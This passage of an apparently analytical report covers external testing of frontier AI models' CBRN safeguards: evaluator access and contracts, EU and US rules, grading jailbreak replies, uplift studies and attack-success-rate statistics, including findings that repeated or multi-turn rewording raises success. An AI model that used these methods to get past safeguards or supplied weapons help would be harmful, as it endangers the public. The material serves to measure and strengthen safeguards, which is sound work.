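| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Secure handling environments; a duty to report incidents |
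| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a tester's login | Hardware security keys; a security check on the evaluator |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the test has ended | Credentials that expire automatically |

Hurel and colleagues say these risks could lead to weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm. To guard against it, they propose vetting evaluators and requiring them to tell the developer about dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours.

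Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous type, so the missing entry for model manipulation is surprising. For access limited to requests and answers, the only risk they rate as high is that someone gets past the safeguards, which is what a safeguard test tries to do. The practical question for a CBRN test is therefore who may see a successful jailbreak and the answers it produced. They rate accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, so the contract should cover the storage and destruction of transcripts as well as access to the model.

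The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the incidents it cites did not involve outside evaluators. In one that involved outsiders, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The report's longer-term proposals are a common vocabulary, shared standards for granting and revoking access, and regular revision as evidence comes in. For the vocabulary, it suggests Charnock and colleagues' black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. These labels are too imprecise for a contract. Charnock and colleagues count a filter's responses as grey-box information, while Hurel and colleagues list input and output filters at the black-box level. Charnock and colleagues also class a helpful-only model as black-box, because the tester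 only sends requests and reads answers. "Black-box access" could therefore mean a version with every safeguard in place or one with none. A contract should name the functions the tester will get.

Hurel and colleagues do not try to define how much access is sufficient. Their framework helps a developer who has agreed to open a model to outsiders, but it gives an evaluator little help in arguing for more access.

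### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies that sign the act's code of practice also commit to using outside evaluators, under the chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can comply with the act in another way.

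CBRN is one of four risks that the code specifies for every signatory. Before releasing a model, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess it for such risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluations must test how well safeguards hold up under attack, and in more depth where the case for release depends on those safeguards. Evaluators should get information such as the system prompt and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

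A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or is otherwise an accepted reference. The second is when the signatory searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. This second exemption may matter most for nuclear weapons, because so much of the relevant expertise is secret. A signatory that relies on it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

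The full text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also covers models already on the market. Signatories commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the least restricted version of it, again with an exemption for similarly safe models. They send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators who tested the model before release, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluators tested it, signatories have to justify their absence.

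Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

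California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The act does not require large developers to use third-party evaluators, but they must publish how they use third parties to assess these risks and, with each new frontier model, what part third-party evaluators played.

At the federal level, CAISI works through agreements with individual companies. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and evaluators from across government may take part. NIST's announcement refers to voluntary product improvements but not to any duty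 to publish findings or power to hold back a release.

### The terms on which testers work

Evaluators who want more access than a customer account provides usually have to accept confidentiality. Under the EU code, those who need to see commercial secrets must agree to protect them, and developers may add a non-disclosure agreement. For CBRN tests, confidentiality also protects the public by keeping dangerous findings from people who could misuse them. A contract should have separate terms for commercial secrets and dangerous details. Otherwise, a developer could cite the danger of the details to withhold a result that is embarrassing but safe to publish, such as the overall success rate.

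Developers commonly want to see findings before publication so that they can fix the fault. For evaluators with access to a released model, the code limits the delay to 30 business days from the day the developer learns of the findings, but allows longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons could easily qualify, so the limit may be weakest for these tests. An evaluator can protect itself by agreeing in advance on a summary that it may publish regardless.

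Evaluators often have little time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed runs. Finding no problems in a week is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in a month, and the published report should state how many days the evaluators had.

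The code requires free access to models after release, but the specialists still have to be paid, often by the developer. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A single fee need not create dependence, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition.

Testers without a contract have the least protection. Someone who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents looks much like an attacker to an account monitor, and the developer may close the account. The code commits signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. However, this promise appears alongside the provisions for evaluators whom the developer has selected, and it probably does not cover a firm that has simply bought an account. Hurel and colleagues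 also list legal protection for good-faith research as a contractual control, so it helps only testers who have a contract. The code's promise also depends on testers not intentionally using their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety. A CBRN tester would be wise to get written confirmation that obtaining dangerous answers and storing them securely does not break this condition.

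### Cooperation and independence

There are strong technical reasons for evaluators to work closely with developers. Developers can tell an evaluator which layer failed, supply a model without safeguards and repair a fault before attackers find it. Through this kind of cooperation, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Government institutes have access to national security information, as CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out, so they can offer developers something in return that a private firm with a customer account cannot.

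Working closely with an evaluator also gives the developer influence over the test. The developer can choose the evaluator, set the scope and timetable, and decide whom to invite next time. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no one asks it to be. It may also have to take the developer's word for some claims. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than none, but outsiders cannot check it.

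Preventing theft can conflict with keeping test prompts out of training. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing test sessions to prevent theft. Under the code, however, developers should not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission, which is sensible because the prompts could end up in training. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the logs and share them with the developer only after a suspected security breach.

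The greater threat to independence is the developer's control over the conclusions, which it can give up without limiting access. An evaluator can accept a helpful-only model and a confidentiality clause and still insist on a fee that does not depend on the result, a guaranteed right to publish the main figures, and permission to say what the developer withheld. If the developer refuses those terms, a buyer may learn more by paying for a smaller test that uses public access.

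## Grading the answers

After a test, someone has to decide which replies contained prohibited help. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* defines the attack success rate in the usual way, as unsafe replies divided by all queries. The same replies can produce very different rates, depending on what counts as unsafe and who grades them.

### A scale of five grades

Suppose a cookery app is meant to keep a restaurant's sauce recipe secret, and a tester asks for it.

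| Grade | What the app might do | What the grader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline | Nothing beyond the reply itself |
| Partial or evasive answer | Name the main ingredients without quantities | How much of the recipe counts as giving it away |
| Compliant, but generic or wrong | Give a full recipe for some other sauce | The real recipe |
| Accurate answer | Give the real recipe | The real recipe |
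| Answer that would help a particular person | Give the real recipe in a form this cook can follow, and explain how to rescue a sauce that has split | What this cook could already do |

Whether an answer helps depends partly on who receives it. The restaurant's chef would gain nothing from the recipe, and someone who has never cooked might not be able to follow it.

Simple software can usually spot a refusal. Weidener and colleagues graded the replies to their control prompts by searching the first 600 characters of each reply for typical refusal phrases. On a separate sample of 150 prompts, this method agreed with their three AI judges 97.3% of the time about whether the model had refused.

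Benchmarks differ much more over partial, generic and wrong answers. Marshall and colleagues count a partial answer as an answer, even if it comes with warnings, but treat generic information as a refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale and counts partial compliance as harmful. It grades willingness to help, so instructions that would never work could still get the top score.

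In the study by Weidener and colleagues, the refusal rate depends heavily on which replies count as refusals. Across all their prompts, including harmless ones, 52.8% of replies complied fully and 15.8% complied partially. The refusal rate is 30.2% if only outright refusals and deflections count, 31.5% if off-topic or truncated replies are added, and 47.3% if partial answers are added as well. If every prompt had been dangerous, an evaluator could have reported a success rate of either 53% or 69% from the same replies, depending on whether partial answers counted as successes. Nine of the 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts, which a yes-or-no grade cannot record.

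### Who does the grading

Domain experts are the only graders who can reliably judge accuracy and usefulness in this field, but they are expensive and they disagree. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked two kinds of expert to assess the same attack plans. For the biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7%, while experts on terrorism, intelligence and law enforcement put it at 25%.

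Lay raters can judge whether a model complied. Most of the 6,642 labels that Schwinn and colleagues collected came from hired raters who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of these labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. But the raters did not have to judge whether the instructions in a reply were correct, and a lay rater in a CBRN test could easily mistake a confident but nonsensical answer for a dangerous one.

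Most large tests use AI judges because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four AI judges' verdicts on 596 replies with the majority verdict of three people. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. The counts below are calculated from Gao's published error rates.

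| Grader | Replies graded harmful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 270 | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% |

The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Phi-3.5-mini flagged about 13% of the harmless replies, while the two Qwen models rarely flagged any. The three general-purpose models missed between 35% (Phi-3.5-mini) and 94% (the smaller Qwen model) of the harmful replies. Today's leading models would probably do much better than these small ones, especially with carefully written instructions. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and gives its error rate.

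AI judges can do well when they have a correct answer to compare with. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) graded accuracy separately from harmfulness and gave the accuracy judge a reference answer for each question. That judge agreed with people on 95–96% of a sample of 100 replies. In a CBRN test, an expert has to write the reference answers, and a file of correct answers is more dangerous than the questions.

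Developers sometimes use an expert to check the AI grader. OpenAI compared its grader with one trusted biosecurity expert for the biological questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), then adjusted the grader and the scoring rubric in response to the expert's feedback. This probably improved the grading, but because the expert helped tune the grader, any agreement between them is weak evidence that other experts would agree with it.

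Grading with a detailed rubric can still be unreliable. In a small study with chemical weapons experts, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that rubric grading matched the experts' preference between two answers 75% of the time. Choosing the longer answer matched it 72% of the time, and a method that compared answers with each other matched it 88% of the time.

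Some evaluators use a jury of several AI judges, which reduces the effect of one model's quirks. The three judges that Marshall and colleagues used for BioTIER reached consensus on about 96% of replies. Weidener and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.887, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their judges gave three different grades to only 2% of replies, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal.

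Judges that agree can still be wrong, though. Schwinn and colleagues tested four specialised safety judges on replies to jailbreak attempts, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Averaging their scores did not solve the problem. The judges tended to misjudge the same replies, and on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

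That result probably exaggerates how bad the judges are in general. The researchers labelled only replies that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But those flagged replies are the ones that determine a reported success rate, and people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

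### How a small error can triple the result

False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare, as they should be for a well-guarded product. Suppose a tester collects 200 replies, of which 4 are harmful. The AI judge flags all 4 but also 5% of the 196 harmless replies, or about 10. The tester reports 14 successes, or 7%, when the true rate is 2%. About 10 of the 14 reported successes are mistakes, even though the judge graded about 95% of the replies correctly.

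Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard correction. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless replies it correctly leaves alone:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is 0.95. The unrounded reported rate is 6.9%, so the formula gives (0.069 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%.

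At high success rates, a judge can instead understate the rate, because there are more harmful replies to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly flags 30% of negative cases and misses 10% of positive ones. It overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above 75%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge in the example had a false-alarm rate of 7% instead of 5%, it would flag about 14 of 200 replies from a model that gave no harmful answers. Telling those two rates apart would take hundreds of hand-labelled replies.

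Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This works only if the precision was measured on the same kind of test. Gao's classifier had a precision of 0.835 on a set in which 45% of the replies were harmful. In the example, only 4 of the 14 flagged replies are harmful, a precision of 0.29. Multiplying the reported 7% by 0.835 would give almost 6%, still about three times the true rate. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision on a labelled sample of the same data.

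The judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested were more accurate on some models' replies than on others'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators who compare models to justify using one set of error estimates for all of them. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

When a CBRN test has few successes, it is usually best to have an expert read every flagged reply, which in the example means 14 replies. The expert should also read a random sample of the other 186 to check for successes the judge missed.

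### From an extracted answer to uplift

If the expert confirms that four of the answers are accurate and that the developer meant to withhold them, the tester has shown that the safeguard failed four times, but not that anyone is closer to having a weapon. Gao cites earlier research which found that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produced replies with little real content. This is one reason for developers to report, as GovAI recommends, how their models perform once someone has bypassed the safeguards.

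Much of the material is also in libraries. Indira Saravanan and Fraser took every reference answer in their test from Wikipedia, including those on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model could therefore answer a harmful question accurately and give the user only what is already in an encyclopedia. This is a good objection to any report that treats each extracted fact as a new danger.

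The argument that this information is already public is weaker against a model that can hold a long conversation. Someone using public sources still has to choose between thousands of them, notice which are wrong or out of date, and work out why a step has failed. This usually takes an expert. Gupta and colleagues therefore define the danger as a reduction in the "time, skill, judgment, or tacit knowledge" that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan. By this definition, a model that corrects a user's mistakes may be more dangerous than one that reveals secret information.

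The studies that Gupta and colleagues list had mixed results on whether models supply this kind of help. In one, 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI models as without. The laboratory trial, with 153 novices, found no significant overall benefit. Fifteen teams planning biological attacks for a RAND study did no better with a model and the internet than with the internet alone. But Anthropic's 2025 trial, with eight to ten people per group, reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without. None of these results is conclusive, because the models and tasks differed and several of the samples were tiny. They do suggest that doing better on computer-based tasks does not necessarily lead to doing better in the laboratory.

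Benchmarks have the same limitation. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached top scores on the publicly described tests, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Such tests leave out many complications of real work, so it is hard to say how much risk a top score implies.

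An uplift study also needs to compare novices who use a model with novices who don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3. One expert graded the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria written by Nemesys Insights. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, citing the small sample and a significant outlier. Those problems make the result uncertain, so they don't support a finding of no uplift. Comparing two models can show whether one helps more than the other, but it can't rule out that both help a great deal.

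### The threshold exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger study that covered all four CBRN domains. They compared an unnamed frontier model, before its release, with ordinary internet search. Under the framework, researchers must define who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack they are studying, and how much improvement would matter.

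The 527 participants had little relevant training. In three of the domains they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attack, under one of three arrangements:

- One group had internet search and no model.
- Another group had the model from the start.
- The remaining group began with search alone, then revised their plans with the model on a second day.

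This design separates generative uplift, where a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so any estimated revisionist uplift could have come partly from the extra four hours of work.

A pool of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. At least two technical and two operational experts read each plan, and another expert joined when scores were far apart. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts, who knew about terrorism or security work, estimated the chances of carrying out each stage and of escaping detection. Both groups then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

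The main threshold was for material uplift. To meet it, the model had to improve results on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for testing many measures, and by at least 10% of that measure's range. The improvement had to appear in both new and revised plans. Most groups had only about 45 people, so the test could easily miss a modest effect, and a negative result does not mean that the model gave no help.

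Further thresholds applied to the model-assisted work on its own. At least 10% of it had to receive an expert-level rating for instruction, and over 70% had to include technical instructions, which the researchers identified by keyword. For reliability, the experts' average estimates of success had to exceed the past success rate of real plots or thefts. The researchers used the technical or the operational experts' average, whichever was lower.

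| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The nuclear scenario ended with delivery, which meant obtaining and moving material. The table omits the keyword threshold because every domain scored at least 96% on it, so it did not distinguish between them.

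The chemical result shows most clearly that expert-level answers do not necessarily provide uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted work as expert-level, but the model did not improve the plans enough to meet the threshold for material uplift. The revised chemical plans improved somewhat in their operational details but not in their science. For this model, the objection about libraries was therefore fairly well supported in three of the four domains.

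Only the radiological domain passed every threshold, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as slightly above the thresholds. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that participants wrote with the model from the start. Technical experts gave those plans an average 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans they revised with the model.

The reliability thresholds deserve less weight than the finding on material uplift. They come from historical records that are sometimes very limited, and the radiological delivery threshold is based on three successes in 42 plots. The estimate of 23% for the radiological plans would have fallen below the chemical or biological threshold, and the 11% for the chemical plans would have met the radiological one. The estimates also include whatever participants could have achieved without the model, so they do not measure uplift. Using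 the lower of the two expert averages also made the thresholds harder to reach. Operational experts put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at almost 20%, far above the 4% threshold, but the result was based on the technical experts' 2.6%.

All these figures are experts' opinions of written plans, since nobody could ethically carry the plans out. They also describe the model before its developer responded to the results by adding training data aimed at the radiological weaknesses and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but give no scores for the second test.

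## Calculating a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a tester sends a product 200 different dangerous prompts, once each, and an expert confirms that four of the replies contain prohibited help. The ASR is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. Two testers can define an attempt quite differently, and a rate of 2% from 200 prompts is less precise than it looks.

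### What counts as an attempt

Four successes in 200 messages can produce three different rates. The table assumes that each success came in a different conversation, or on a different question.

| How the tester used the 200 messages | What counts as an attempt | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 different prompts, once each | A prompt | 4 ÷ 200 = 2% |
| 50 questions, four tries each | A question, successful if any try works | 4 ÷ 50 = 8% |
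| 20 conversations of ten messages each | A conversation, successful if any reply gives help | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |

All three rates are legitimate. The first measures how often a single request succeeds, while the other two describe what a more persistent person could get.

Published studies define attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts a harmful request once, however many tries it took. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counts every attempt, so a request that Franco disguised in six ways appears six times in the total. Readers often cannot tell which method a study used. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that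 the published code often omitted the calculation.

One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method got 392 replies to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two figures therefore can't show which method was better.

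Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests on one model, and the ranking reversed when they changed how many replies each method could use. The first method had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could use up to 25 replies per question and the second could use only one. When each could use up to five, the second had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The new limit also changed how the first method searched for a wording that worked, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

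### The margin of error

Another 200 prompts of the same kind might have produced two successes, or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For small tests with yes-or-no results, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval:

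[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.02 and n = 200, the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the true rate could plausibly be less than half the measured rate or two and a half times as high.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. For the same test it gives 0.1% to 3.9%, which leaves out some of the higher rates that matter most to a buyer. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a test finds no successes, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero and wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

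In fact, zero successes in 100 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A product that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 attempts without a failure about once in 20 tests (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A handy rule is to divide three by the number of attempts. (The Wilson interval puts the upper end slightly higher, at 3.7%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

By the same rule, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If none of the 37 public chemical prompts in FORTRESS succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

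These calculations treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 prompts were 50 questions in four wordings each, and all four successes were wordings of one question. If the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the tester has one success in 50. The rate is still 2%, but the interval widens to between 0.4% and 10.5%. In real tests, results for different wordings of a question will usually be neither fully independent nor identical. Bowyer and colleagues found that even a standard correction for grouped questions gave unreliable intervals in small tests, and they prefer Bayesian methods that model the groups directly.

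The difference between two products' rates has a margin of error too. If a second product gave prohibited help on 10 of the 200 prompts, its rate would be 5%, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. That is two and a half times the first product's rate, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If both products received the same prompts, the tester should compare their results prompt by prompt, because this can detect smaller differences.

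No interval accounts for badly chosen questions or mistaken grades. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that one study had classed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged only one to be a clear violation. Adding more prompts of that kind would have narrowed the interval without making the result more meaningful.

### Many tries at the same question

Someone who wants dangerous information need not give up after one refusal. If every try had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be:

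1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance of getting at least one answer in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. On this calculation, a product that refuses 98% of the time would answer most of the questions at least once if each were asked 50 times.

However, the 2% is an average over 200 prompts, and some prompts may be much more likely to succeed than others. Each of these products would have an expected ASR of 2% on a single try:

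| Chance of success on each try | Prompts answered at least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 2% for all 200 prompts | 64% |
| 20% for 20 prompts, zero for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for four prompts, zero for the rest | 2% |

Trying each prompt only once cannot show how these products differ. The first is slightly weak across all the prompts, while the last has four gaps that its developer could probably close once it knew about them.

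Measured success rates are usually well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan of attacks that hide instructions in a prompt. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts (the formula predicts 38%) and 63% within 100 (the formula predicts 99%). In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% to 80% when testers made 25 attempts at each, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. Neither test concerned CBRN information, but the same statistical problem applies to tests that do.

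*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of tries, k. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, it would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster. Success rates therefore keep rising with more tries, but more slowly than the formula predicts, because the prompts that have not yet succeeded are the hard ones. The Gray Swan figures roughly fit this pattern, since each tenfold increase in tries cut the negative logarithm by about 60%.

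Products with the same one-try rate can also have different success rates over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the older model Llama 2 at different settings for how much its answers vary. On most settings, the one-try rate stayed near 20%, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more varied. The more varied settings lowered the chance of success on a single try for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, which made those others more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

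The results of repeated tries at the same prompt can also depend on each other. A filter that reacts to particular words will block an unchanged prompt every time, so 50 tries provide little more information than one. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal may improve with practice, so the formula could give too low a figure. If the developer suspends the account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker gets only ten tries instead of 50.

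Testers should therefore directly measure success over many tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests that have succeeded against the number of tries. If a tester has only a one-try rate, the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate over many tries, as long as each try repeats the same prompt and doesn't affect the others. This is because differences between prompts can only make the true rate lower than the formula's result. An attacker who adapts between tries could exceed that limit.

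Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 50 plainly harmful, undisguised requests. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, an AI judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while one researcher who read the responses informally estimated about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time. However, this was a small, old model, and few of the requests concerned CBRN weapons.

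Repeated tries also multiply a grader's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report a success on 39.5% of questions after 50 tries each, even if every reply was harmless. An expert should confirm at least one flagged reply before the tester counts a question as a success.

Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should compare it with plain requests repeated the same number of times. For example, a security firm might report that its new method raised the success rate from 2% to 60%. If the method used 50 tries per question, asking each question plainly 50 times might have worked equally well. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 undisguised requests 50 times each on Llama 2, with a setting that made its answers highly varied, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier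 study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the answers.

### Averages, medians and pooled rates

Reports on several models often reduce them to a single figure. Suppose the tester in the example tries two more models and gets these results:

| Model | Successes | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Second | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| Third | 80 | 100 | 80% |

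Someone choosing a model needs the separate rates for all three. Their average is 28%, which isn't close to any model's rate. The median, or middle value, is 3%, and it would still be 3% if the third model's rate fell to 10%. The weighted rate, which is all successes divided by all attempts, is 90 ÷ 500, or 18%. If the tester had also made 200 attempts on the third model and its rate had held, the weighted rate would be about 28%, even though no model would be less safe.

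Pooling the four CBRN domains can hide a weakness in the same way. Suppose the 200 prompts contained 50 for each domain and all four successes were in chemistry. The overall rate is 2%, but the chemistry rate is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%, with an interval of about 3% to 19%. The clustering is unlikely to be a coincidence, because if the domains were equally well guarded, all four successes would fall in a single domain only about 1.4% of the time. The other domains each had zero successes in 50 attempts, but that doesn't show they are safe, since the true rate in each could still be as high as about 6%.

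Franco, for example, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The overall success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 8.19% for the two types of attack that he used on all three models. For requests about psychological manipulation, one of 55 subcategories, the rate was 45.6%.

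Pooling types of attack can also make a model look safer. Franco's counts for Claude Opus 4.8 add up to 1,315 successes in 66,954 attempts, or about 2%. But 70% of those attempts used fixed disguises, which succeeded only 0.17% of the time. The most effective method, revising requests based on the model's replies, succeeded 8.52% of the time. A developer could lower its published ASR by adding attempts that were bound to fail.

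Pooling also gives every success the same weight, however serious it is. One of CAISI's five tasks was to make an AI agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to make it steal a user's files and demand a ransom. CAISI argues that the ransom task deserves attention even though it succeeded less often. For the same reason, a CBRN tester should report BioTIER's two restricted sets separately.

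### Cisco's study of 15 models

In May 2026 the technology company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of two kinds of test. It covered 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Two of the 15 were the same xAI model with its reasoning switched on and off.

In the single-turn test, each of the 15 models received 2,006 prompts, 30,090 in total, and gave one reply to each. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The table shows nine of the 15 models. The single-turn figures for Nova Micro and Nova Lite are calculated from the published differences.

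| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
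| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

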